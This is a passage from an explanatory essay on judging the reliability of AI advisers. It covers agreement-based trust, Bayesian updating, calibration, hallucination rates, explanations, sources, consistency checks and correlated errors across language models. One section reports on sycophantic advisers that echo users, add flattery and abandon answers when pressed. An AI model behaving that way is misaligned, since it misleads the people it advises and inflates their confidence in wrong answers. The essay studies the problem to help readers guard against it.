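Other differences probably contributed. People in the dot experiment encountered each adviser 100 times, while the students had four conversations before their test. The dot experiment also showed everyone their own overall score after each block of trials, so even the group without feedback had some idea of their own accuracy. Guessed dates can be wrong by a wide margin, unlike choices between two options. Jones and colleagues add that a conversational adviser can explain away an implausible answer with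 rhetoric or an invented reason. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from them how much each difference matters.

### When the adviser shares the person's mistakes

In ordinary life, a person's errors and an adviser's errors are often related. An analyst and a language model may have read the same mistaken article, and they will then confidently agree on a wrong answer. In their second experiment, with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy to see which one people follow. One adviser agreed with the participant 80 percent of the time but was right only 60 percent of the time. She agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong (83 percent) than when they were right (79 percent), so her agreement should have made people a little less sure. Another adviser agreed 60 percent of the time and was right 80 percent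 of the time.

Without feedback, people's trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed with them, with no detectable effect of accuracy. Their use of the advice also followed agreement, but accuracy had a weaker, borderline effect, so they may have noticed some differences in accuracy that their ratings did not reflect. Feedback made the ratings more sensitive to accuracy, but people still trusted advisers who agreed with them more than equally accurate advisers who disagreed.

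In the third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, the three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. They differed only in when they agreed. The first tended to support the participant's correct answers when the participant was already sure, the second did so when the participant was unsure, and the third adviser's agreement did not depend on the participant's confidence. Support for a correct answer is more useful to someone who is unsure, and people with feedback did trust the second adviser more than the first. Without feedback, people preferred the first adviser to the third. They also seemed to prefer the first to the second, but that difference was not significant.

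### How wrong beliefs protect themselves

The simple trust rule leaves out what a person already knows about the adviser. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure of an answer, and an independent adviser known to be right 90 percent of the time disagrees. That person should now be only 31 percent sure (0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9)). When the adviser's accuracy is uncertain, the person has to revise beliefs about the question and the adviser at once. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can be used for both.

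The calculation can go badly wrong if the person is confident and mistaken. Suppose they think the adviser is equally likely to be the 90 percent or the 60 percent kind, and they are 95 percent sure of a wrong answer. When the adviser correctly contradicts them, their confidence in the answer should fall to 86 percent, but the chance they give to the better kind of adviser should also fall, from 50 to 25 percent. This makes the adviser's next correction less persuasive. If they are again 95 percent sure and wrong on a second question, the adviser's correction lowers their confidence only to 90 percent, and on a third only to 92. After these three correct contradictions, they give the better kind of adviser a 4 percent chance.

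This person reasoned correctly from their beliefs at every step. Their only mistake was being 95 percent sure of answers that were less likely than that to be right. An adviser that shared their errors would have gained credibility by the same reasoning.

Pescetelli and Yeung simulated many agents judging each other in this way. Two groups of agents, equally accurate on average but with opposite biases, made 1,000 rounds of two-option judgements, took advice from one another and adjusted their trust. They came to trust both groups about equally when feedback was regular, but trusted their own group more when feedback was rare and the evidence on each question was weak. If every agent was unbiased and the errors were independent, the same rule let them identify the more accurate agents without any feedback, although inaccurate agents were worse at it. The simulation cannot show that human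 groups divide for this reason, but it shows that they could, even if everyone is honest and willing to listen.

### Advisers that tell people what they already think

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they already think, produces agreement regardless of accuracy. An adviser that always echoes the person will agree ten times out of ten. An honest adviser who is right 90 percent of the time has only a 22 percent chance of agreeing ten times in a row with a person who is right 95 percent of the time. If the two advisers seemed equally likely beforehand, an unbroken run of agreement therefore makes the sycophantic one more likely.

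Echoing distorts the evidence from disagreements less. An adviser that echoes half the time disagrees half as often, whether its independent answers are good or mediocre, so the ratio of 41 to 14 stays the same. This holds only if good and mediocre advisers echo equally often.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that comes close to testing how people respond to an adviser that repeats their own answers. In the experiment, 493 online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. On ten hard cases, the software switched between two equally accurate statistical models so that its prediction matched the participant's own answer nine times, five times or once. Participants were right on only 45 percent of the hard cases, so agreement gave them no reason to think better of the system. On the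 whole, those it had agreed with more often did not rely on it much more in later cases.

People without feedback became more confident in themselves when the system agreed with them more often. Those it had matched five times rated their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those it had matched once. Matching nine times added a further 0.17 points, though the evidence for this increase was weaker. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. Agreement may therefore do harm even if it doesn't make people trust the adviser more, because it can make them surer of answers that are no better than before.

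These were statistical models that gave a prediction and a probability, but a chatbot can also add praise. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers flattered people more often when defending an answer the person already held, so in ordinary use people may hear agreement and praise together. When told to defend a false answer, the advisers abandoned it in 8 percent of conversations, and in 11 percent if the person had disagreed from the start. When defending a true answer, they abandoned it in only one of 1,467 conversations.

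So in that experiment, an adviser that backed down had almost certainly been wrong. But it was defending answers it had been assigned, so the result may not apply to an adviser that tends to agree with the user. Such an adviser might abandon a correct answer as easily as a wrong one, and a person who keeps pressing until it agrees learns little about who was right.

### How sure people should be of themselves

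All of these calculations depend on c, the person's own accuracy, which they usually have to estimate from how sure they feel. People with calibrated self-confidence are right, for example, 80 percent of the time when they feel 80 percent sure, but most people are not calibrated. In *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 128 people made 20 predictions about other people's incomes. By the study's threshold, 116 of them were overconfident and one was underconfident.

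Overconfidence makes good advisers look worse. Someone who thinks they are right 95 percent of the time, but is actually right 75 percent, will agree with an independent adviser who is right 90 percent of the time on 70 percent of questions. If they put their imagined accuracy into the formula, they will estimate the adviser's accuracy at only 72 percent. They will estimate a 60 percent accurate adviser at 56 percent, so the 30-point gap between the two advisers will look like about 17 points.

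This could contribute to people's tendency to discount advice, a familiar pattern in research on human advice. Across three studies, *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) found that people were very confident in their first estimates and had little trust in advice, and that both predicted how much they discounted it. Participants gave advice more weight when the task was difficult and they felt less sure of themselves.

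People who are unsure of their own judgment may ignore an AI's errors even when they are able to notice them. In Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, participants relied somewhat less on a model that contradicted them on cases they felt sure about if they had also felt sure about the cases on which it agreed with them. If they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about, the confident disagreements made no detectable difference. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments, because the researchers had to drop about a quarter of the participants from the analysis to make the groups comparable.

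Telling people that they are overconfident is not enough to correct it. In a second study, Cau and Spano told 159 people whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. Those who then made 20 more predictions without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. People who answered first and then saw an AI system's prediction improved on both measures, but Cau and Spano attribute the improvement to people moving their answers and confidence towards the AI's, rather than judging its advice more critically. The confidence people report just after consulting an AI system may therefore partly reflect the system's confidence.

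### Testing an adviser before relying on it

These findings suggest a test that takes about an hour. The museum conservators who need advice on an unfamiliar plastic could begin with questions about plastics they have treated themselves. They should write down their own answer to each question before asking the AI system, and keep it out of the conversation. Writing it down prevents them from deciding afterwards that they had known the AI's answer all along. It doesn't stop them from yielding too readily once they see the advice, as Cau and Spano's participants did, and it is useless if the wording of the question gives the answer away.

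They should record how sure they are of each answer, as a percentage, so that a disagreement on something they know well counts for more than one on a guess. These percentages may be overconfident. If they can check some of their own answers, they should find out how often they are right when they say 90 percent, and use that figure instead of their stated confidence.

The best test questions are ones whose answers they know independently of anything the AI system is likely to have learned from. Records of how the museum's own objects have aged are better than a standard handbook, because a mistake in the handbook may have reached both the conservators and the system. On questions with verified answers, c is effectively 1, and the agreement rate is simply the adviser's accuracy. Even ten such questions can separate a good adviser from a mediocre one:

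| Wrong answers out of ten | Odds that the adviser is right 90% rather than 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | about 1 to 4 |

Questions that people can already answer are often easier than the ones they need help with, so an adviser that answers them correctly may still be wrong about the new plastic.

Finally, they should keep a running count, across sessions, of the times the system contradicts an answer they were sure of. Otherwise they may repeat the students' mistake of doubting single claims but not the adviser. They should check each contradiction where they can. If the system is right, the conservators learn that it has information they lack and that they were too confident. If they mark the system down when they cannot check, they may be doing so for a correct answer.

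People should also be concerned if the adviser rarely disagrees with them. A person who is right 95 percent of the time and an independent adviser who is right 90 percent of the time would agree on 30 two-option questions in a row only about once in a hundred attempts. If that happens, the questions may have been too easy, or the system may be repeating their own views back to them. They can test for the second possibility by starting a new conversation, giving an answer they know is wrong as their own opinion, and seeing whether the system corrects it.

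## Using the advice's confidence, explanations and consistency

The conservators who tested an AI system on plastics they knew must still judge its reply about the one they don't know. The reply may include a confidence percentage, several paragraphs of reasoning and a list of references. Like agreement, each of these cues is useful only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones, however reassuring it feels.

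### How sure the adviser sounds

A language model's internal probabilities give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. The model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question the probability it gives to "B" can serve as its confidence in B. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with what 122 readers could infer from the models' written explanations. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 percent of pairs. The readers' confidence was higher for the right answer in 59 to 60 percent of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50 percent.

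The models are now several generations old, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but chatbots still don't usually show their internal probabilities. A user can ask for a percentage, although Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the percentages chatbots stated were less accurate than their internal probabilities.

Readers do respond to doubt when the text expresses it. Another 179 people read explanations saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and they were more confident when the wording was surer. When the researchers kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they rarely knew a better answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of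 the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can leave the question open or ask somebody else.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's expressed confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, first without help and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice had a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label was calibrated on eight puzzles, meaning high for right advice or low for wrong advice. It was miscalibrated on seven, meaning low for right advice or high for wrong advice, and medium on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label was calibrated and by 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

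People whose first answer was wrong mostly accepted correct advice when it was labelled high-confidence, but mostly rejected it when it was labelled low-confidence. A high-confidence label on wrong advice also made people more likely to give up a correct answer, though they still kept it more than half the time.

The experiment shows that people act on the label, which helps them when the label is right. It doesn't compare users of a calibrated system with users of a miscalibrated one, because every participant saw both sorts of label mixed together. Participants rated the calibrated advice as more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they sensed the other advice was miscalibrated. But the difference is small, and the calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so the puzzles' difficulty could explain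 part of both results.

### Calibration needs an answer key

The usual measure of calibration sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If an adviser states 95 percent confidence on half of its answers and 65 percent on the rest, but is right on only 80 and 60 percent of them respectively, its calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 points. Calculating this error requires the ground truth, because the adviser's replies show its confidence but not how often it is right. A low error also doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. An adviser that states 80 percent confidence on every answer and is right 80 percent of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence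 doesn't help identify which answers to check.

The conservators have the system's stated confidence about the new plastic but no known answer to check it against. To use that confidence, they have to assume that the system is as well calibrated on this question as on others. Suppose the system stated 90 percent confidence on each of 1,000 questions with known answers and got 900 right, making it perfectly calibrated overall. If 900 of the questions were about common plastics and it got 855 of those right, it got only 45 of the 100 questions about rare plastics right. The new plastic probably resembles the rare ones more.

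Calibration may change between tasks. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence was too high on multiple-choice questions and somewhat too low on short trivia questions. But they used different models for the two tasks, so the difference may have come from the models.

### Answering without knowing

An adviser can also express low confidence by declining to answer, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.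 The lowest rates in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79 percent. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer roughly 57 percent of the time.

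This rate is not the chance that a given answer is wrong. If a is the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, and we ignore partial answers, the share of its answers that are wrong is:

h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a))

For Claude Fable 5.2 this is about 13 percent. A model that could correctly answer only 10 percent of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 8 percent would usually decline the rest, but 42 percent of the answers it gave would be wrong.

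When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. The best score is now 67, a large improvement given that the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Models now have far more knowledge, but some of the strongest still guess on over half of the questions they can't answer correctly. When one of these models answers a question on a novel task, the fact that it answered is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct. The test can't measure how often they guess on novel tasks, because all of its questions have known answers.

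### Length and explanations

A person's long, fluent answer can be a sign of knowledge, because someone who knows little about a subject will often hesitate or run out of things to say, but a language model can write at length about anything. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations from about nine words, which stated only the answer and its certainty, to a typical 64 to 115 words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When right and wrong answers were compared in pairs, readers ranked the right one higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with the shortest ones. The researchers didn't vary fluency separately, but a model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones.

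An explanation has a better claim to be useful, because an argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a faulty step, and a reader may find it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether readers do. They gave 308 people difficult two-option questions along with replies from a fictional AI model. The replies were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and three links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model:

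| Contents of the reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the AI gave only an answer, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and made people less inclined to investigate. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65 percent of participants said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, compared with 28 percent if it had one.

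Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why each wrong answer was correct. Most readers accepted its arguments, so a plausible explanation alone is weak evidence that an answer is right.

Explanations don't replace feedback either. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, ran two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, on predictions about speed dating. Feedback on outcomes reliably made people give more weight to an AI system's predictions. Charts of the factors behind the predictions had a smaller and less reliable effect. Neither improved people's accuracy much.

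### Sources that readers rarely open

Sources were the only feature Kim and colleagues added that improved people's reliance whether the answer was right or wrong. When shown without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Sources can do this because they contain evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so a reader who opens one can find out if the model has misread or contradicted it.

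However, 189 of the 308 participants opened no source. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly only 37 percent of the time if they had opened a source, compared with 24 percent if they hadn't. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

The sources in this experiment were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. Some participants wrote that just having links made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant references might increase reliance without giving readers anything useful to check. The conservators should be especially careful if the reply cites a study of their exact plastic, since as far as they know nobody has treated it before.

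### Warnings and highlighting

Designers have tried to make readers more careful by changing how they present advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such changes with 400 people, who answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, with the less probable words highlighted in red or pink, or with the final answer removed so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

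On the logic questions, participants whose first answer differed from the advice followed it at these rates:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With improbable words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer removed | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting lowered both rates by similar amounts, so people mainly followed the advice less. A word may be improbable because the phrasing is unusual rather than because the claim is doubtful, and readers can't tell which from the colour. Removing the answer made people more independent but also made good advice harder to use. In the jar task, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 percent.

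Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. It had the same wording on every answer, so people could not have used it to identify wrong advice. If the effect is real, the disclaimer must have made people examine the arguments more closely. But the evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce such a result about once in 25 comparisons, and Bo and colleagues made a dozen comparisons without correcting for the number. The disclaimer did not significantly improve this balance for the jars. People who see a disclaimer on every answer may also learn to ignore it.

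On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they did so correctly, so their confidence afterwards was again a poor guide to whether they had made the right choice.

### Contradictions and repeated answers

Readers can recognise a contradiction without knowing the ground truth, and can then infer that at least one of the statements is false. One reply in Kim and colleagues' experiment stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. Contradictions like this appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared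 with 83 percent when it didn't.

Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence, since nine of the 12 wrong explanations were consistent. If an answer had a 50 percent chance of being right beforehand, these counts suggest that a consistent explanation raises that chance to only 57 percent (12/21).

People can overrate agreement among an adviser's own verdicts, just as they overrate its agreement with them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The researchers chose cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow right advice more often (75 percent of the time instead of 70)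 but override wrong advice less often (36 percent instead of 42).

This change came from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, people overrode 37.5 percent of wrong advice when they didn't see the separate verdicts and 25 percent when they did. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. The verdicts came from separate requests to the same model, GPT-5.1, so both could be wrong in the same way. People relied on agreement here when it wasn't a sign of accuracy, though it may be one in ordinary use.

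Shared mistakes also limit a test that anyone can run, which is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer that is only a guess will tend to vary. Suppose that, on 100 questions with four options, a system always gives the right answer to 80, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and picks at random on the other 10. If we ask each question n times and keep only the questions on which the answer never changes, we can expect this share of the answers to be right:

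(80 + 10/4ⁿ) / (90 + 10/4ⁿ⁻¹)

Asking once gives 82.5 percent accuracy, asking twice 87 percent and asking five times 89 percent. Further repetition adds almost nothing, because five rounds already remove nearly all of the guesses and repetition cannot remove the ten stable mistakes. For example, a model that learned a false claim from a faulty handbook can repeat it every time.

On a novel task, the system might always answer 40 questions correctly, always give the same wrong answer to another 30, and guess on the remaining 30. Even if each question were repeated endlessly, only 40 of the 70 consistent answers, or 57 percent, would be right. Someone with a single question can't tell which of these situations they are in.

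Contradictions can set an upper limit on accuracy. If a system answers a set of questions twice and contradicts itself on 20 percent of them, at least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so its average accuracy over both sets of answers can't be above 90 percent. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because the system may give the same wrong answer both times.

### What each cue is worth alone

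The conservators should ask the question in several separate conversations, rewording it each time and leaving out earlier answers. If the system recommends cold storage in one conversation and warns against it in another, they should treat the question as unsettled. Such a contradiction is the strongest evidence they can get from the replies alone. If the recommendation never changes, they can rule out some guesses but should become only slightly more confident.

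A source is only as useful as what the conservators learn by reading it. If it reports how a related plastic aged in the cold, they can judge for themselves whether the comparison holds, and they no longer depend on the system for that step. Similarly, an explanation helps if they can check the chemistry in it. If they can't, it is little more useful than the bare answer, however long or fluent it is.

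Low stated confidence, or an admission that the system doesn't know, is a good reason to look elsewhere for an answer, particularly if the system usually answers even when it is unsure. It doesn't justify doing the opposite of what the system recommends. High stated confidence deserves weight only if the system has been right on similar questions when it stated that level of confidence. Without such a record, the conservators should ignore the percentage.

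People also shouldn't treat the advice's confidence, explanation and consistency as independent evidence. If the system learned something false about a family of plastics, that one mistake can lead it to state 95 percent confidence, give a coherent explanation and repeat the same recommendation in five conversations.

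## Comparing several advisers that cannot be checked

Repeating a question to one AI system can't remove a mistake that the system makes every time, so a person might also ask other systems, hoping they don't share the mistake. If the advisers' mistakes are unrelated, the answers of three advisers are enough to work out how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers. But language models' mistakes are usually related, so this calculation overestimates how accurate some of them are.

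### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose advisers A, B and C answer the same long list of two-option questions and err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, just as a person and one adviser do. The algebra is easier if we replace each adviser's accuracy p with x = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an adviser who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. If a(A,B) is the rate at which A and B agree, then:

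a(A,B) = p(A)p(B) + (1 − p(A))(1 − p(B)) = (1 + x(A)x(B)) / 2

2a(A,B) − 1 = x(A) × x(B)

The pairs A–C and B–C give two more equations of the same form, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the equations for A–B and A–C and dividing by the one for B–C leaves the square of x(A):

x(A) = √[(2a(A,B) − 1)(2a(A,C) − 1) / (2a(B,C) − 1)]

Suppose A and B agree on 74 percent of questions, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. The products x(A)x(B), x(A)x(C) and x(B)x(C) are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so x(A) is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and A is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C. A and B alone would not have been enough, because 74 percent agreement also fits two advisers who are each right about 85 percent of the time.

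Three advisers who were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree with each other at the same rates. To rule this out, we have to assume most of the advisers do better than chance. The method also needs many questions. In this example, the estimate for A would typically be off by about eight percentage points with 100 questions and by two or three with 1,000.

A bank could try this on applicants it has refused by running three scoring systems on thousands of their applications and counting how often each pair agrees.

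Doctors faced this problem long before anyone studied it in AI. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating, without knowing the true entries, how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes. The method handles questions with more than two possible answers and observers who make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates against those answers. It then recalculates how likely each answer is, giving more weight to observers with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

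Later researchers applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extended the product structure above to larger groups. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical rules. For example, if nothing can belong to two particular categories at once, a classifier that puts something in both must have made a mistake. Its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real data sets. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts a method from epidemiology that compares classifiers across several populations.

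### When advisers share mistakes

Suppose A and B are still right 90 and 80 percent of the time, but now share more of their mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2 percent of questions (0.1 × 0.2). Instead both are wrong on 7 percent, which raises their agreement rate from 74 to 84 percent. C's errors remain independent of theirs. The formula now gives these estimates:

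| Adviser | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The method overestimates the accuracy of the linked pair and underestimates that of the only independent adviser. Sometimes the error is obvious because an estimate is impossible. If B made every mistake that A makes, the two would agree 90 percent of the time and the estimate for A would be 102 percent. More often the estimates look plausible, and three copies of one system would each receive an estimate of 100 percent however inaccurate the system was.

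Advisers' errors can be related even if the advisers don't copy each other or learn from the same texts, because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose three advisers are each right on 95 percent of the easy questions and 55 percent of the hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Even if their errors are independent within each half, the formula gives each adviser's accuracy as 82 percent when it is really 75 percent.

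The bank would face another version of this problem if 95 percent of its applicants would repay and all three systems predicted repayment for everybody. The systems would always agree, so their estimated accuracy would be 100 percent, even though they would miss every default.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random choice.

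Even unrelated models would share more mistakes than random choice predicts, because mistakes tend to cluster on the most tempting option. But the models' similarities went beyond that. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Accurate models may share more errors partly because they err mostly on questions where the wrong answers are most tempting or the answer key is wrong.

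More recent tests have found the same pattern in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

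*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when models made rough numerical estimates, they tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. This limits the benefit of averaging, which works best when some guesses are too high and others too low. Averaging 15 models would have shrunk the bias almost fourfold if their biases had been independent, but on one set of questions it didn't shrink the bias at all.

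Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent advisers a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli measured how strongly each pair's errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that one model's error tells us nothing about the other's and 1 means that both err on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of effective votes:

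effective votes = number of advisers / (1 + (number of advisers − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Three such judges would be equivalent to 1.7 and five to 2.0, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

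Kohli's ground truth was the majority view of 100 people, and on many items those people disagreed. Models that agreed on a defensible minority reading would be counted as making the same error. This disagreement probably doesn't explain much of the result, because on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products sold online, found a similar figure. Its 21 judges, some of them the same model with different instructions, were worth about 2.6 votes.

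Advisers can also all fail together more often than the average correlation between pairs implies. Suppose A and B each err on half of the questions, independently of each other, and C errs exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. The errors of any two are independent, yet all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions instead of an eighth. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs had implied a little over 2 percent. No vote among those models could have scored above 94.8 percent, because no model answered the remaining problems correctly. All the models failed on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

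### What a second opinion adds

How often two advisers are wrong together depends on how accurate they are as well as on how closely their errors are related. Let e(A) and e(B) be their error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this standard formula to separate the two causes:

share wrong together = e(A)e(B) + ρ√[e(A)(1 − e(A))e(B)(1 − e(B))]

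In the example where A and B share errors, ρ is 0.42, close to the average in Kohli's panel. Suppose someone relies on A and asks B for a second opinion on two-option questions:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 74% | 84% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 97% | 92% |
| Share of A's errors that B exposes by disagreeing | 80% | 30% |

Adviser A alone is right 90 percent of the time. If adviser B's errors are independent of A's, B's agreement raises the chance that A is right to 97 percent. If their errors are correlated, agreement raises it only to 92 percent, and B agrees with seven in ten of A's mistakes. Correlated errors also make agreement more common, so a person who asks B may feel reassured more often with less reason.

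When the two advisers disagree in the correlated case, A is right 81 percent of the time. A person who knew this would keep A's answer unless they had further evidence, so they would use the second opinion mainly to decide which answers to investigate.

A vote can still help someone who cannot tell which adviser is best. In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine judges scored 72.0 percent, while its members averaged about 67.5 percent. Someone who picked a judge at random would therefore have gained more than four points on average by using the vote instead, along with some protection against picking a poor judge. The best judge scored 71.8 percent in that test and beat the panel by between two and a half and six and a half points on the other three, but Kohli needed an answer key to identify it.

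Voting works better when the voters' errors are less correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers that one strong model produced for each problem. On all seven benchmarks, choosing by agreement with other models gave better results than taking the strong model's own most frequent answer, with gains of half a point to 20 points.

### Mistakes that two advisers must share

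People can count some of the mistakes two advisers share, without knowing the right answers, by looking for contradictions that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that each accept both claims must have made the same mistake.

Suppose two models judge the same 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so the contradictions reveal six shared errors. In the other four, both models accept only the false claim, and their answers look exactly like those of two models that answered correctly.

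Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. On three of their data sets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. From contradictions alone, one could conclude only that at least 2 to 11 percent were false. The models answered yes or no without reasoning first, so models that reason before answering might share fewer such mistakes.

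The method gives a minimum rate of shared error but no useful maximum, because it counts contradictions, and mistakes that are consistent with each other produce none. To rule out a high rate of shared error, a person needs to know some of the correct answers or make an assumption about how the advisers' mistakes are related.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Another approach asks people what they think others will say. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed it for questions where nobody can establish the truth, such as what people privately think of a product. Each person gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. Part of their score is the logarithm of a ratio:

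score for an answer = log(share of people who gave it / average share predicted)

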